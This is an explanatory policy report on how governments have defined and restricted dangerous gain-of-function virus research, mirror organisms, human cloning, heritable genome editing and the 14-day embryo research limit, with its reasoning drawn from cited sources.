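In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the papers without key details. The board had existed for years, but it probably hadn't known what a problematic paper would look like until it saw these two. It changed its mind in March 2012 after reading revised versions, which made clear, among other things, that the ferrets infected through the air in Fouchier's study had survived. Both journals then published in full. The Dutch government had also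 required Fouchier to get an export licence, as it would for a controlled machine tool, before he sent his final paper to *Science*.

### What "gain of function" covers

People came to call such experiments "gain of function", which is a poor legal category because biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new ability. If courts read it literally, a law against gain of function would ban much of modern biology. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, point out that scientists make synthetic insulin by giving cells the ability to produce it. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* notes that even growing cells in a dish gives them a chance to mutate and gain some function.

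In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) found 20,099 papers that use the phrase "gain of function" in their title or abstract. Nearly three-quarters dealt with mutations in human genes, such as those in cancer, and mentioned no microbe. Only 145 seemed to concern dangerous work, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. Another 47 studied drug resistance, mostly in strains found in nature. Of the remaining 39 experiments, 15 appeared to meet the US government's criteria for dangerous research.

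The same researchers also found 62 papers in which scientists moved a gene linked to disease from one microbe into another and gave the second microbe a new harmful ability, but only 12 of these papers used the phrase "gain of function". An official who searched grant proposals for the phrase would therefore find many harmless projects and miss most of the ones worth checking.

### Six American policies

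American officials have instead tried to define dangerous research by the germ involved, the expected result, or both. The 2012 policy listed seven results, and most later policies have reused them. They cover research that would:

- make a germ more harmful
- weaken immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- help it resist treatment or escape detection
- make it more stable or easier to spread
- change which species or tissues it can infect
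- make a population more susceptible to it
- recreate an extinct or eradicated germ

| Policy | What triggers review or a ban | Who decides | Projects caught | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 oversight policy | One of the seven results, in work on 15 listed germs and toxins | Funding agencies, joined in 2015 by researchers' institutions | No full public count | Unlisted germs, and institutions without federal money |
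| 2014 funding pause | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals | Funding agencies | 21 halted, 10 of which later got exemptions | Other germs, and privately funded work |
| 2017 framework | Work expected to enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency refers projects to a health department panel | A handful | Viruses as they occur in nature, and work the department doesn't fund |
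| 2024 policy | Category 1: one of nine results, in over 100 germs and toxins. Category 2: making a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Institutions and funding agencies, with extra review for Category 2 | None, because it never took effect | Institutions without federal money |
| May 2025 order | One of the seven results, in any germ or toxin, if the work could seriously harm society | Funding agencies | At least 22 tuberculosis awards, and others | Privately funded work, for which officials were to write a separate plan |
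| July 2026 policy | Much the same, with a ban for likely cases and review for possible ones | Researchers, their institutions, a national review body and funding agencies | Projects flagged in 2025 remain paused | Institutions without federal money, and most purely computational work |

A list of germs is easy to apply, because scientists know whether they are working with anthrax. But the 2012 policy would not have covered any of Godbold's 15 dangerous experiments, because its list came from the government's register of high-risk agents, and none of the viruses and bacteria in those experiments was on that register.

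In 2014, the White House paused new funding for work on three kinds of virus while officials wrote a longer-lasting policy. It was responding to several accidents at government laboratories that summer. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers elsewhere found forgotten vials of smallpox.

The resulting 2017 framework covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which spreads very easily but kills a small share of those it infects, might not have qualified. The health department's review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine. The panel depended on referrals from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which had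 usually already decided it wanted to fund the work.

The 2024 policy lowered the threshold to include pathogens that would probably cause "moderate to severe disease", but still left funding agencies to decide which projects qualified for the stricter review. Universities had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

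Trump's order applied the seven results from 2012 to every germ and toxin. At the NIH, staff in the infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they thought were not dangerous. The agency's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and had the full list paused, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those affected. Twelve had been flagged under the part of the definition on resistance to treatment. Memoli also named another 172 awards for possible suspension.

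Tuberculosis is a good test of the definition, because it kills more than a million people a year and drug resistance is a main reason that treatment fails. Some of the tuberculosis experiments it covers may have been risky. But a definition that covers so much basic research on an existing disease is too broad to single out work like the ferret studies.

### The 2026 policy

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than ten months late. It is dated 20 July, and officials published it on 28 July. In the NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

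The policy bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the seven results, if the work could have significant negative consequences for society. Research that merely could produce such a result is "potential" dangerous research. A funder may still support it, but only after a review to make sure it doesn't fall under the ban. The policy also forbids funding for any life sciences research in countries of concern.

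Researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either class. If they think it may, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits with them. A single national review body must then examine the project and the plan for preventing a forbidden result before the agency can fund it. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that work is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose up to five years of federal life sciences funding.

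The policy still does not cover most private research. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report its privately funded dangerous research to its main funder every year, but the policy only encourages a company with no federal grants to set up similar oversight. Officials acknowledge that stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy also allows scientists to design new biological agents on a computer, provided no country or institution of concern takes part. It applies once they propose to make the agent in a laboratory.

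The review body was due by mid-October and the agencies' guidance by mid-November. A 17 November summary of the policy by the law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions neither. Under the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects remain paused until both exist. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their committees. The NIH is separately rewriting its biosafety rules, which govern how laboratories handle dangerous material, not which experiments are off limits.

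### Predicting the result

All these policies require scientists to predict the result of an experiment that they are usually doing because they don't know the result. This is easy when a team proposes to make a lethal flu virus more contagious, because the dangerous result is the stated goal. It is much harder when a team proposes to combine parts of two poorly understood viruses to find out what happens.

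In 2016 the NIH had to decide whether its funding pause covered a project by EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology to study altered bat coronaviruses. NIH scientists had concerns but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The group campaigns against what it sees as lax oversight, so its account is not neutral. But the NIH itself told Congress in 2021 that one of the altered viruses had unexpectedly made mice sicker than the original did. It also said that EcoHealth had failed to report the result immediately, which EcoHealth disputes. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source. The case shows that a project can fall outside a definition when officials approve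 it and arguably inside it a year or two later.

The 2026 policy requires researchers to stop at once and notify officials within 24 hours if their work may have unexpectedly become prohibited research. This is sensible, but the virus already exists by then. The policy can also punish researchers for failing to recognise dangerous work that nobody anticipated.

Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that the same seven results define both banned and reviewable research. The legal difference therefore depends on how likely a result is, with a "substantial risk" leading to a ban and a "non-trivial likelihood" leading to review. The policy gives no figure for either. If experts think an experiment has a one in twenty chance of making a virus more contagious, one committee could reasonably ban it and another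 could send it for review. A footnote adds that possible medical benefits should also be weighed, which makes the decision even harder to predict.

Experts can disagree about whether research is dangerous even when they know its results. Three biodefense specialists, each with more than 15 years of experience, read 22 published virus papers for Godbold's study. They agreed that nine described dangerous work and six did not, but split on the other seven, according to *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026). Reviewers who have only a proposal will probably disagree more, because they don't yet know the results.

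Godbold and colleagues recommend a catalogue of genes with known harmful functions. Review committees would then have a firmer basis for their decisions, because they could check what a particular gene does to its host. But they acknowledge that nobody can currently tell from a new virus's genome whether it could cause a human pandemic, because how a disease spreads depends on the whole virus, its host and how people behave.

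Defining dangerous research by its results still has an advantage over using a list. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of risky experiments, argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no number of lists can cover everything scientists might try. He therefore welcomes the policy's case-by-case review, and says the policy would have stopped the ferret experiments.

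### Is the research worth the risk?

The main argument for strict limits is that a pandemic virus is dangerous even if everyone handling it means well. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that the chance of an accident may also be easier to measure than the chance that somebody will misuse the results. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby estimated that each year of work on such viruses in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Fouchier replied that with his laboratory's precautions an outbreak should happen less than once in billions of years.

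Fouchier's figure is hard to believe. Laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS within about a year of the end of the 2003 epidemic. His laboratory was probably safer than theirs, but an estimate in billions of years allows almost no chance of an unforeseen mistake. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also uncertain, because it applies the record of ordinary high-security laboratories to a few exceptional ones.

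Strict limits would do little harm if the forbidden experiments had small benefits. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, researchers do this work partly to spot dangerous mutations early, forecast epidemics and develop vaccines. Critics answer that health agencies collect too few animal samples, too slowly, to make much use of a list of mutations to watch for. Companies also designed their COVID-19 vaccines from the published genome within weeks of the outbreak, without anyone first making a more dangerous version of the virus.

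Defenders of the research have a stronger case when they talk about the wider field. To learn whether a germ could become resistant to a new drug, scientists often have to let it develop resistance under controlled conditions. The ASM (2026), the main American society of microbiologists, says that the new policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and that the policy labels some research as dangerous even though it followed all existing safety rules. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told reporters that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The government says the policy does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

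Vague rules can also discourage research that they permit. In an NZ Herald article published before the 2025 order, nearly two dozen American virologists said their profession was backing away from sensitive experiments. Some had stopped proposing them because research plans got stuck in long, opaque government reviews. It is hard to say how much of the abandoned work was valuable, and critics would welcome the loss of some of it. But careful scientists may be the most likely to give up, since people who worry about the rules will also worry about a five-year funding ban.

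These complaints are stronger objections to a broad definition than to a ban on the riskiest experiments. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* (Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues, 2023) reports that workshop scientists with varied opinions agreed that such research makes up a very small fraction of biology. Governments could probably ban that fraction with little loss if they could reliably identify it in advance.

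### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each. Chemists can make the reversed versions, and in principle somebody could eventually build a whole bacterium from them, though nobody has yet.

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody try to create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering their normal defences. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The scientists thought such an organism was at least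 a decade away. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

Michael Kay, a biochemist who develops mirror-image drugs, and the others who signed the warning wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue. The body's enzymes struggle to break these molecules down, so a mirror-image drug could last longer than an ordinary one, and a drug cannot reproduce.

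Support for this line grew in 2025, when UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. But at meetings in Paris and Manchester that year, scientists disagreed about how far short of a living cell research should stop. They argued largely about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror-image drugs much cheaper to produce, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror organism. Controlling this precursor would therefore hinder drug development.

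Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism is still far out of reach and that fear of one should not halt work on mirror-image molecules. Other synthetic biologists also thought it was too early for restrictions. But the danger being distant can also be a reason to act now. No company or patient yet depends on mirror bacteria, so a ban on making them would deprive people of almost nothing.

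The American policy of July 2026 adopted a narrow version of the ban. The first of its seven results is making a germ more harmful, and a footnote specifies that this includes the "creation of mirror organisms". Wain-Hobson called the footnote excellent. It avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what research will produce, because a team will know whether it is trying to build a mirror bacterium, even if nobody knows exactly what the bacterium would do. But the footnote doesn't mention mirror ribosomes, so reviewers will have to decide whether work on one is a step towards a forbidden organism or ordinary drug research. The policy applies only to research with American federal funding, so it does not cover Zhu's laboratory.

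## Why have the bans on human cloning held, and is the ban on heritable genome editing as strong?

Laws on human cloning and heritable genome editing mostly forbid one physical act, so scientists seldom have to predict what an experiment will produce, as they do under policies on dangerous virus research. In many countries a scientist may clone or edit a human embryo in a laboratory dish, usually with a limit on how long it may grow, but nobody may place it in a womb. Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so a child who develops from it can pass the change on to later generations.

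To clone a person, a scientist would remove the nucleus from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a donor's body cell. The egg can then develop into an embryo with nearly the same DNA as the donor. In research cloning, the scientist takes stem cells from the embryo after five or six days, which destroys it. In reproductive cloning, a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb. Both procedures create the embryo in the same way, so an inspector couldn't tell from the embryo which one the scientist intended.

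The transfer of a cloned embryo to a woman's uterus is much easier to observe than the scientist's intention. It needs a clinic and a willing woman, and if it works, a child is born about nine months later. A DNA test could then prove that the child was a clone, because its DNA would match an older person's almost exactly.

### Dolly and the first bans

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Its scientists had fused 277 eggs with udder cells, which produced 29 embryos and one lamb. The same technique might work in people, so governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning within weeks, California banned reproductive cloning the same year, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty against it for signature in 1998. Dozens of countries eventually passed bans.

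Britain's 1990 law regulating embryos defined them partly by fertilisation, which cloning skips. In November 2001 the High Court therefore held that the law didn't cover cloned embryos. Within weeks Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman any embryo created other than by fertilisation. Higher courts later ruled that the 1990 law did cover cloned embryos.

The US Congress never passed a ban. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to prohibit all human cloning, but many senators wanted to protect research cloning, and neither side could get its version through the Senate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says nobody may try to clone a person without its permission, and several states have their own bans.

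### The treaty that failed

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to ban research cloning too, because they objected to creating human embryos in order to destroy them. Negotiators gave up on a treaty in November 2004. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life.

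The United Nations record of the debate shows that governments agreed little on what the declaration meant. Britain voted against it because "human life" might include research embryos. South Africa abstained and argued that research cloning was consistent with the declaration because such cloning aimed to protect human life. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the text lacked consensus.

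Singapore's representative said that every country still wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but complained that other governments had "hijacked" the effort. His complaint had merit, because a treaty limited to reproductive cloning would probably have attracted very wide support. But a government that regards destroying an embryo as killing a human being might have considered a treaty that did not ban research cloning worse than no treaty.

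### Why there is no human clone

No one has produced a verified human clone. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned girl had been born, but it never provided a DNA test. Even cloning human embryos for research took much longer than expected. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have obtained stem cells from cloned embryos, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon was the first to succeed, in 2013.

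In 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. With cells from an adult, which most people who wanted a clone would have to use, they transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and the two infants born both soon died.

These numbers probably best explain why there are no human clones. A doctor with similar results would have to put dozens of women through failed pregnancies, with a good chance of producing no living child. The risk of prison is a further deterrent, but the law can't be the whole explanation, since some countries have no clear ban.

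Moral revulsion also matters. Gallup's polls have long found that more than four-fifths of Americans consider human cloning morally wrong. But many people were also disturbed by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before the first healthy baby was born in 1978, and most of them got used to it. Revulsion towards cloning might fade too if the procedure became safe.

Demand for human cloning is weak because IVF, donated eggs and sperm, and adoption already give people other ways to become parents. A clone of a dead child would be a younger genetic twin, not the same child. Still, some owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, so a few people would probably pay for a human clone if the risk were low. No safe and reliable technique for cloning humans has existed, so the bans have not been tested against one.

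The bans did not cover animal cloning, and companies now clone polo ponies, prize cattle and pets. Research cloning also stayed legal in many places, but most stem-cell scientists turned to a different method. In 2006 and 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan showed how to turn ordinary cells, first from mice and then from humans, back into cells resembling embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Research cloning, which had divided the UN, therefore became much less important within a few years.

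### He Jiankui

Heritable editing appeals to more people than cloning does, because it might let a couple have a healthy child who is genetically their own. One scientist has already used it to start pregnancies.

In November 2018 a reporter for MIT Technology Review found a Chinese trial registration describing a plan to edit embryos and transfer them to women. He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, then announced that twin girls had already been born from edited embryos. He said he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, to make the girls resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Their father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent transmission to a baby by washing the sperm, so the girls had little to gain from the editing.

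The case shows that people can recognize a violation of a ban on transfer only if they know the embryos were edited. According to the Chinese court that tried He, the doctors who transferred the embryos didn't know that he had edited them. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and the Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement. None of them made this information public.

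In December 2019 a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. By then a third edited child had been born. Chinese guidelines from 2003 had prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos but set no specific criminal penalty. In 2021 China made implanting a cloned or edited human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without government support, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

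The organisers of the scientific summit where He Jiankui presented his work called it irresponsible. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that in 2020 the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society said it was "difficult to envision" how anyone could check all of an embryo's cells before transfer. Editing often changes some cells and misses others, leaving the embryo a genetic mosaic. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and these may be fine when others are not.

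### The law in late 2026

| Country | Cloning or editing embryos for research | Placing one in a womb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal in most states, but without federal money | A budget rider blocks editing; only some states have laws against cloning |
| Britain | Legal with a licence | A crime |
| China | Legal under ethics rules | A crime since 2021 |
| Canada | A crime | A crime |

Seventy countries prohibit heritable editing by law, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Other countries have unclear rules or none. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines, for example, set conditions for heritable editing even though an older statute appears to forbid it.

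The American ban on heritable genome editing is indirect. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new biological treatment on people. Since late 2015, Congress has attached a condition, known as a rider, to the FDA's annual funding that stops the agency from accepting applications involving deliberately modified embryos, so a trial cannot lawfully start. The rider lapses with the budget, so Congress has to keep renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later.

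The House again included the rider in the 2027 spending bill it passed in June 2026, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). Congress had not finished the 2027 spending bills when the financial year began in October. *The Topline* (Steptoe, 2026) reports that a stopgap law funds the government until 11 December. Such laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the ban should remain in force for now.

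These rules allow somatic editing, which changes body cells that play no part in reproduction, so patients don't pass the changes on to their children. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, and doctors have since corrected a single letter of a sick baby's DNA.

### The companies

Three American start-ups announced or considered plans for embryo editing in 2025. Two, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, soon closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of heritable editing. The third, Preventive, has raised about $30 million and has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to Business Standard (2025). The company says it will not try to start a pregnancy unless it can first show that editing is safe.

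Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, has since started Origin Genomics in New York. According to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), the company tests editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, which is legal, and hopes to persuade Congress to lift the rider.

The technique is also improving. Older CRISPR tools cut both strands of the DNA, which sometimes destroyed a whole chromosome in embryos. Base editing changes a single letter without cutting both strands. In 2026 researchers at Columbia University used it in embryos that they never intended for pregnancy (Gefen, 2026, *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos*). Estimates of when editing might be ready vary widely. Max Berry, a biotech founder, told a conference in June 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three gene-therapy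 societies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

Few couples seem to need heritable genome editing for strictly medical reasons. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can make several embryos by IVF, test them and transfer a healthy one. This doesn't work for couples whose embryos will all inherit the disease, but Undark cites an estimate that they account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. There may be thousands of such couples in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common.

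Many more couples have some healthy embryos but not enough. Nicole Ezra, who donated embryos to Origin and invested in it with her husband, has an inherited disorder that causes bowel cancer, and each of her embryos has a 50% chance of inheriting it. If a couple in this position gets three embryos from a round of IVF, the chance that all three are affected is one in eight. Editing could help these couples, but current methods work best before an embryo is old enough to test, so a clinic would have to edit the healthy embryos too.

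Some founders want to edit embryos for more than preventing disease. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder said he wanted to make people's lives better, not just stop them from being sick, according to NPR (2025). Intelligence depends on many genes as well as upbringing, so nobody knows how to edit an embryo to make a clever child. A company might still find customers for a weak or imaginary benefit, since other companies already sell embryo screening for height and IQ.

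The ban on heritable editing seems weaker than the ban on cloning. More people want what it forbids, investors are paying for the research, and the American ban needs regular renewal. An edited child would also be harder to identify than a clone. If a clinic corrected one faulty DNA letter and a parent also carried a healthy copy of the gene, the child might appear to have inherited the healthy copy. No further births have come to light since the third edited child from He Jiankui's work, but this is less reassuring than the absence of verified clones.

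### Ban, moratorium or licence

People who want a permanent ban argue that embryo screening already meets nearly all the medical need, so the main market for editing would be enhancement. Berry, who favours editing, agrees that this would be the main market and told the same conference that there was no real benefit in using editing to cure disease. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, worries that parents would feel obliged to edit. He gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and reluctantly chooses a different skin colour for a child.

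A permanent ban would also keep the rule simple. If the law allowed the transfer of edited embryos only to prevent serious disease, officials would have to decide what counts as serious, and whether lowering a child's future risk of heart disease is treatment or enhancement. But a permanent ban would also rule out editing for the few couples whom screening can't help, which would be hard to justify to them if editing became safe.

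Others want a pause, including the three gene-therapy societies, which called in May 2025 for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) recommends stronger laws, no funding or academic rewards for scientists who break the moratorium, and limits on their access to equipment and materials. Some private controls already exist. The Broad Institute, which licenses the newer editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable editing.

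That November, the societies responded to the start-ups by repeating their call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026), co-written by the alliance's chief executive, Tim Hunt, cites the lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved ethical questions. The alliance represents companies that develop somatic treatments, which a scandal over edited babies could badly damage, but this doesn't make its safety argument wrong. The ten-year length of the pause is harder to justify, since nobody knows when the evidence will be good enough and a fixed date may encourage companies to prepare for the pause to end.

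Supporters of regulated permission would first allow heritable editing for couples who have no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Tie argues that if editing proves safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. Public support for her position is limited. In a 2020 Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favoured gene editing to treat a baby's serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist, fears that patients will travel to countries with looser rules, which is an argument for offering them supervised editing in their own countries once the technique is ready.

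Britain has tried something similar with mitochondrial donation, which replaces faulty mitochondria, small structures in the egg that carry a few genes of their own. A daughter born this way can pass the donated genes to her children. Parliament exempted the treatment from its general ban in 2015, and a regulator must approve each patient's case. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births. The American rider blocks the same treatment, but in 2016 a New York doctor, John Zhang, announced that a baby had been born after he transferred an embryo made this way to a patient in Mexico.

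## What happened to the 14-day limit on embryo research once laboratories could reach it?

Countries that let scientists clone or edit human embryos in a dish usually limit how long any embryo may stay there. The 14-day rule forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of a structure called the primitive streak if that comes sooner. For decades scientists could not have broken this rule because their embryos died much earlier. In 2016 they grew embryos to within a day or two of the limit, and the rule began to restrict experiments that people wanted to do.

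### What happens at two weeks

Five or six days after fertilisation, a human embryo is a hollow ball of perhaps 200 cells, most of which will form the placenta and other supporting tissue. In a pregnancy, it implants in the womb over the following week. Around day 14 or 15, a thickened band called the primitive streak appears on the small disc of cells that will become the body. The streak marks the line from head to tail. Cells moving through it form three layers. One later develops into skin and nerves, another into muscle and blood, and the third into the gut.

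Day 14 is also roughly the last point at which an embryo can split into identical twins. Some philosophers and theologians argue that no individual human being exists before then, since one embryo could still become two people. An embryo can't feel anything at 14 days because it has no nerve cells, and it still can't for some time afterward. Sentience is therefore a reason to have a limit, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be day 14 in particular.

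### Where the number came from

The 14-day limit first appeared in official advice in 1979. The Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, concluded that research on IVF could be acceptable if no embryo was kept beyond 14 days, when implantation is normally complete. The department never acted on the advice and let the board lapse the next year.

The British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to study the new fertility treatments. In its 1984 report, the committee recommended the same limit and asked for Parliament to make breaking it a crime. According to *Human embryo research*, by the law firm Bristows, the committee weighed the medical benefits of research against fears of "unscrupulous scientists" and the view that embryos deserve special protection.

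The committee accepted that development is continuous and that no single stage settles the moral question, but it thought only a precise limit would reassure the public. Warnock later said that everybody can count to 14. Anyone with access to a laboratory's records can check a limit set in days. If the law had instead allowed research "until the embryo resembles a person", scientists and their critics could have argued about every experiment. Kaplow's case for precise rules over vague standards applies well here.

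This reasoning left the exact day open to attack, because if no stage is decisive, 13 or 20 days would be just as easy to count. Warnock's supporters could reply that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that the committee had at least chosen a day close to a real biological change. That is a good argument for having a limit, but a weak one for choosing 14 days over another number. People who believe that a human being exists from fertilisation made the more basic objection that no number of days is acceptable. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

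In 1985 British MPs gave initial approval, by 238 votes to 66, to a bill that would have ended embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned hard for the research, and in 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow it up to the 14-day limit.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 forbids anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. It treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting any time the embryo was frozen. Breaking the rule is punishable by up to ten years in prison. A regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), must license every research project.

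Many other countries copied the limit. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands put it into law, and scientists in China and the United States have followed it as a guideline. Germany, Austria and Italy are much stricter about embryo research in general, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

### A limit nobody could reach

When Parliament passed the Act, embryos in a dish usually died after seven to nine days because they had no womb to implant in, so the limit hardly restricted researchers. In the Netherlands, two ministers told the Senate that officials had never needed to enforce the limit actively, because keeping an embryo alive for longer was technically impossible (Hermans and Sterk, 2026, *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport*).

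Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls the rule remarkable for lasting well over three decades. It gave scientists and the public a settled framework, and fertility medicine advanced a great deal under it. But for most of those years, compliance was little evidence that the rule restrained research, because laboratories could not yet keep embryos alive for 14 days.

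In May 2016 two teams, led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz at Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou at Rockefeller University, reported growing human embryos for 12 to 13 days. The teams let the embryos attach to the bottom of a dish, using a growth medium that Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory had developed for mouse embryos. To many biologists' surprise, the embryos kept organising themselves without any tissue from a mother.

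Both teams then ended their experiments because of the rule. Brivanlou's decision is the more informative because his laboratory might have learned something by continuing, yet it followed a guideline that no federal law enforced. The US Congress forbids federal funding for research that destroys embryos but sets no time limit on privately funded research.

The technique has improved since. In 2019 Chinese teams kept monkey embryos alive for about 20 days, and in 2020 another Chinese team reported growing human embryos to day 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because of the law, not technical limits. But Hermans and Sterk told the Dutch Senate that growing embryos for so long is still very difficult and that scientists have published little about it. Both could be right if only a few laboratories have mastered the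 method.

### The push for 28 days

Calls for a longer limit began at once. When the 2016 results came out, *Nature* also published an article in which the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues urged governments to reconsider the rule.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, the field's main professional body, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. Its new guidelines said that a project should go ahead only if local law allowed it, the public broadly supported it and specialist reviewers found it justified, though many people read the change as permission. The society did not suggest a new maximum, which critics considered a serious omission. The guidelines can't override a statute, so they made little immediate difference in Britain. They matter more in the United States, where no federal statute imposes the limit.

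In November 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days, according to *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*, published by the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity that supports the change. Scientists often call the third and fourth weeks of development a "black box", because they can't grow embryos that old and rarely obtain tissue from pregnancies that early. By the end of the fourth week the heart has started to beat and the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord is closing. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* lists the hoped-for benefits, including fewer early miscarriages and better prevention or treatment of heart defects and spina bifida.

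Sarah Norcross, PET's director, adds that the current limit discourages scientists even from projects that approach 14 days. If so, the rule is deterring some research it was meant to permit.

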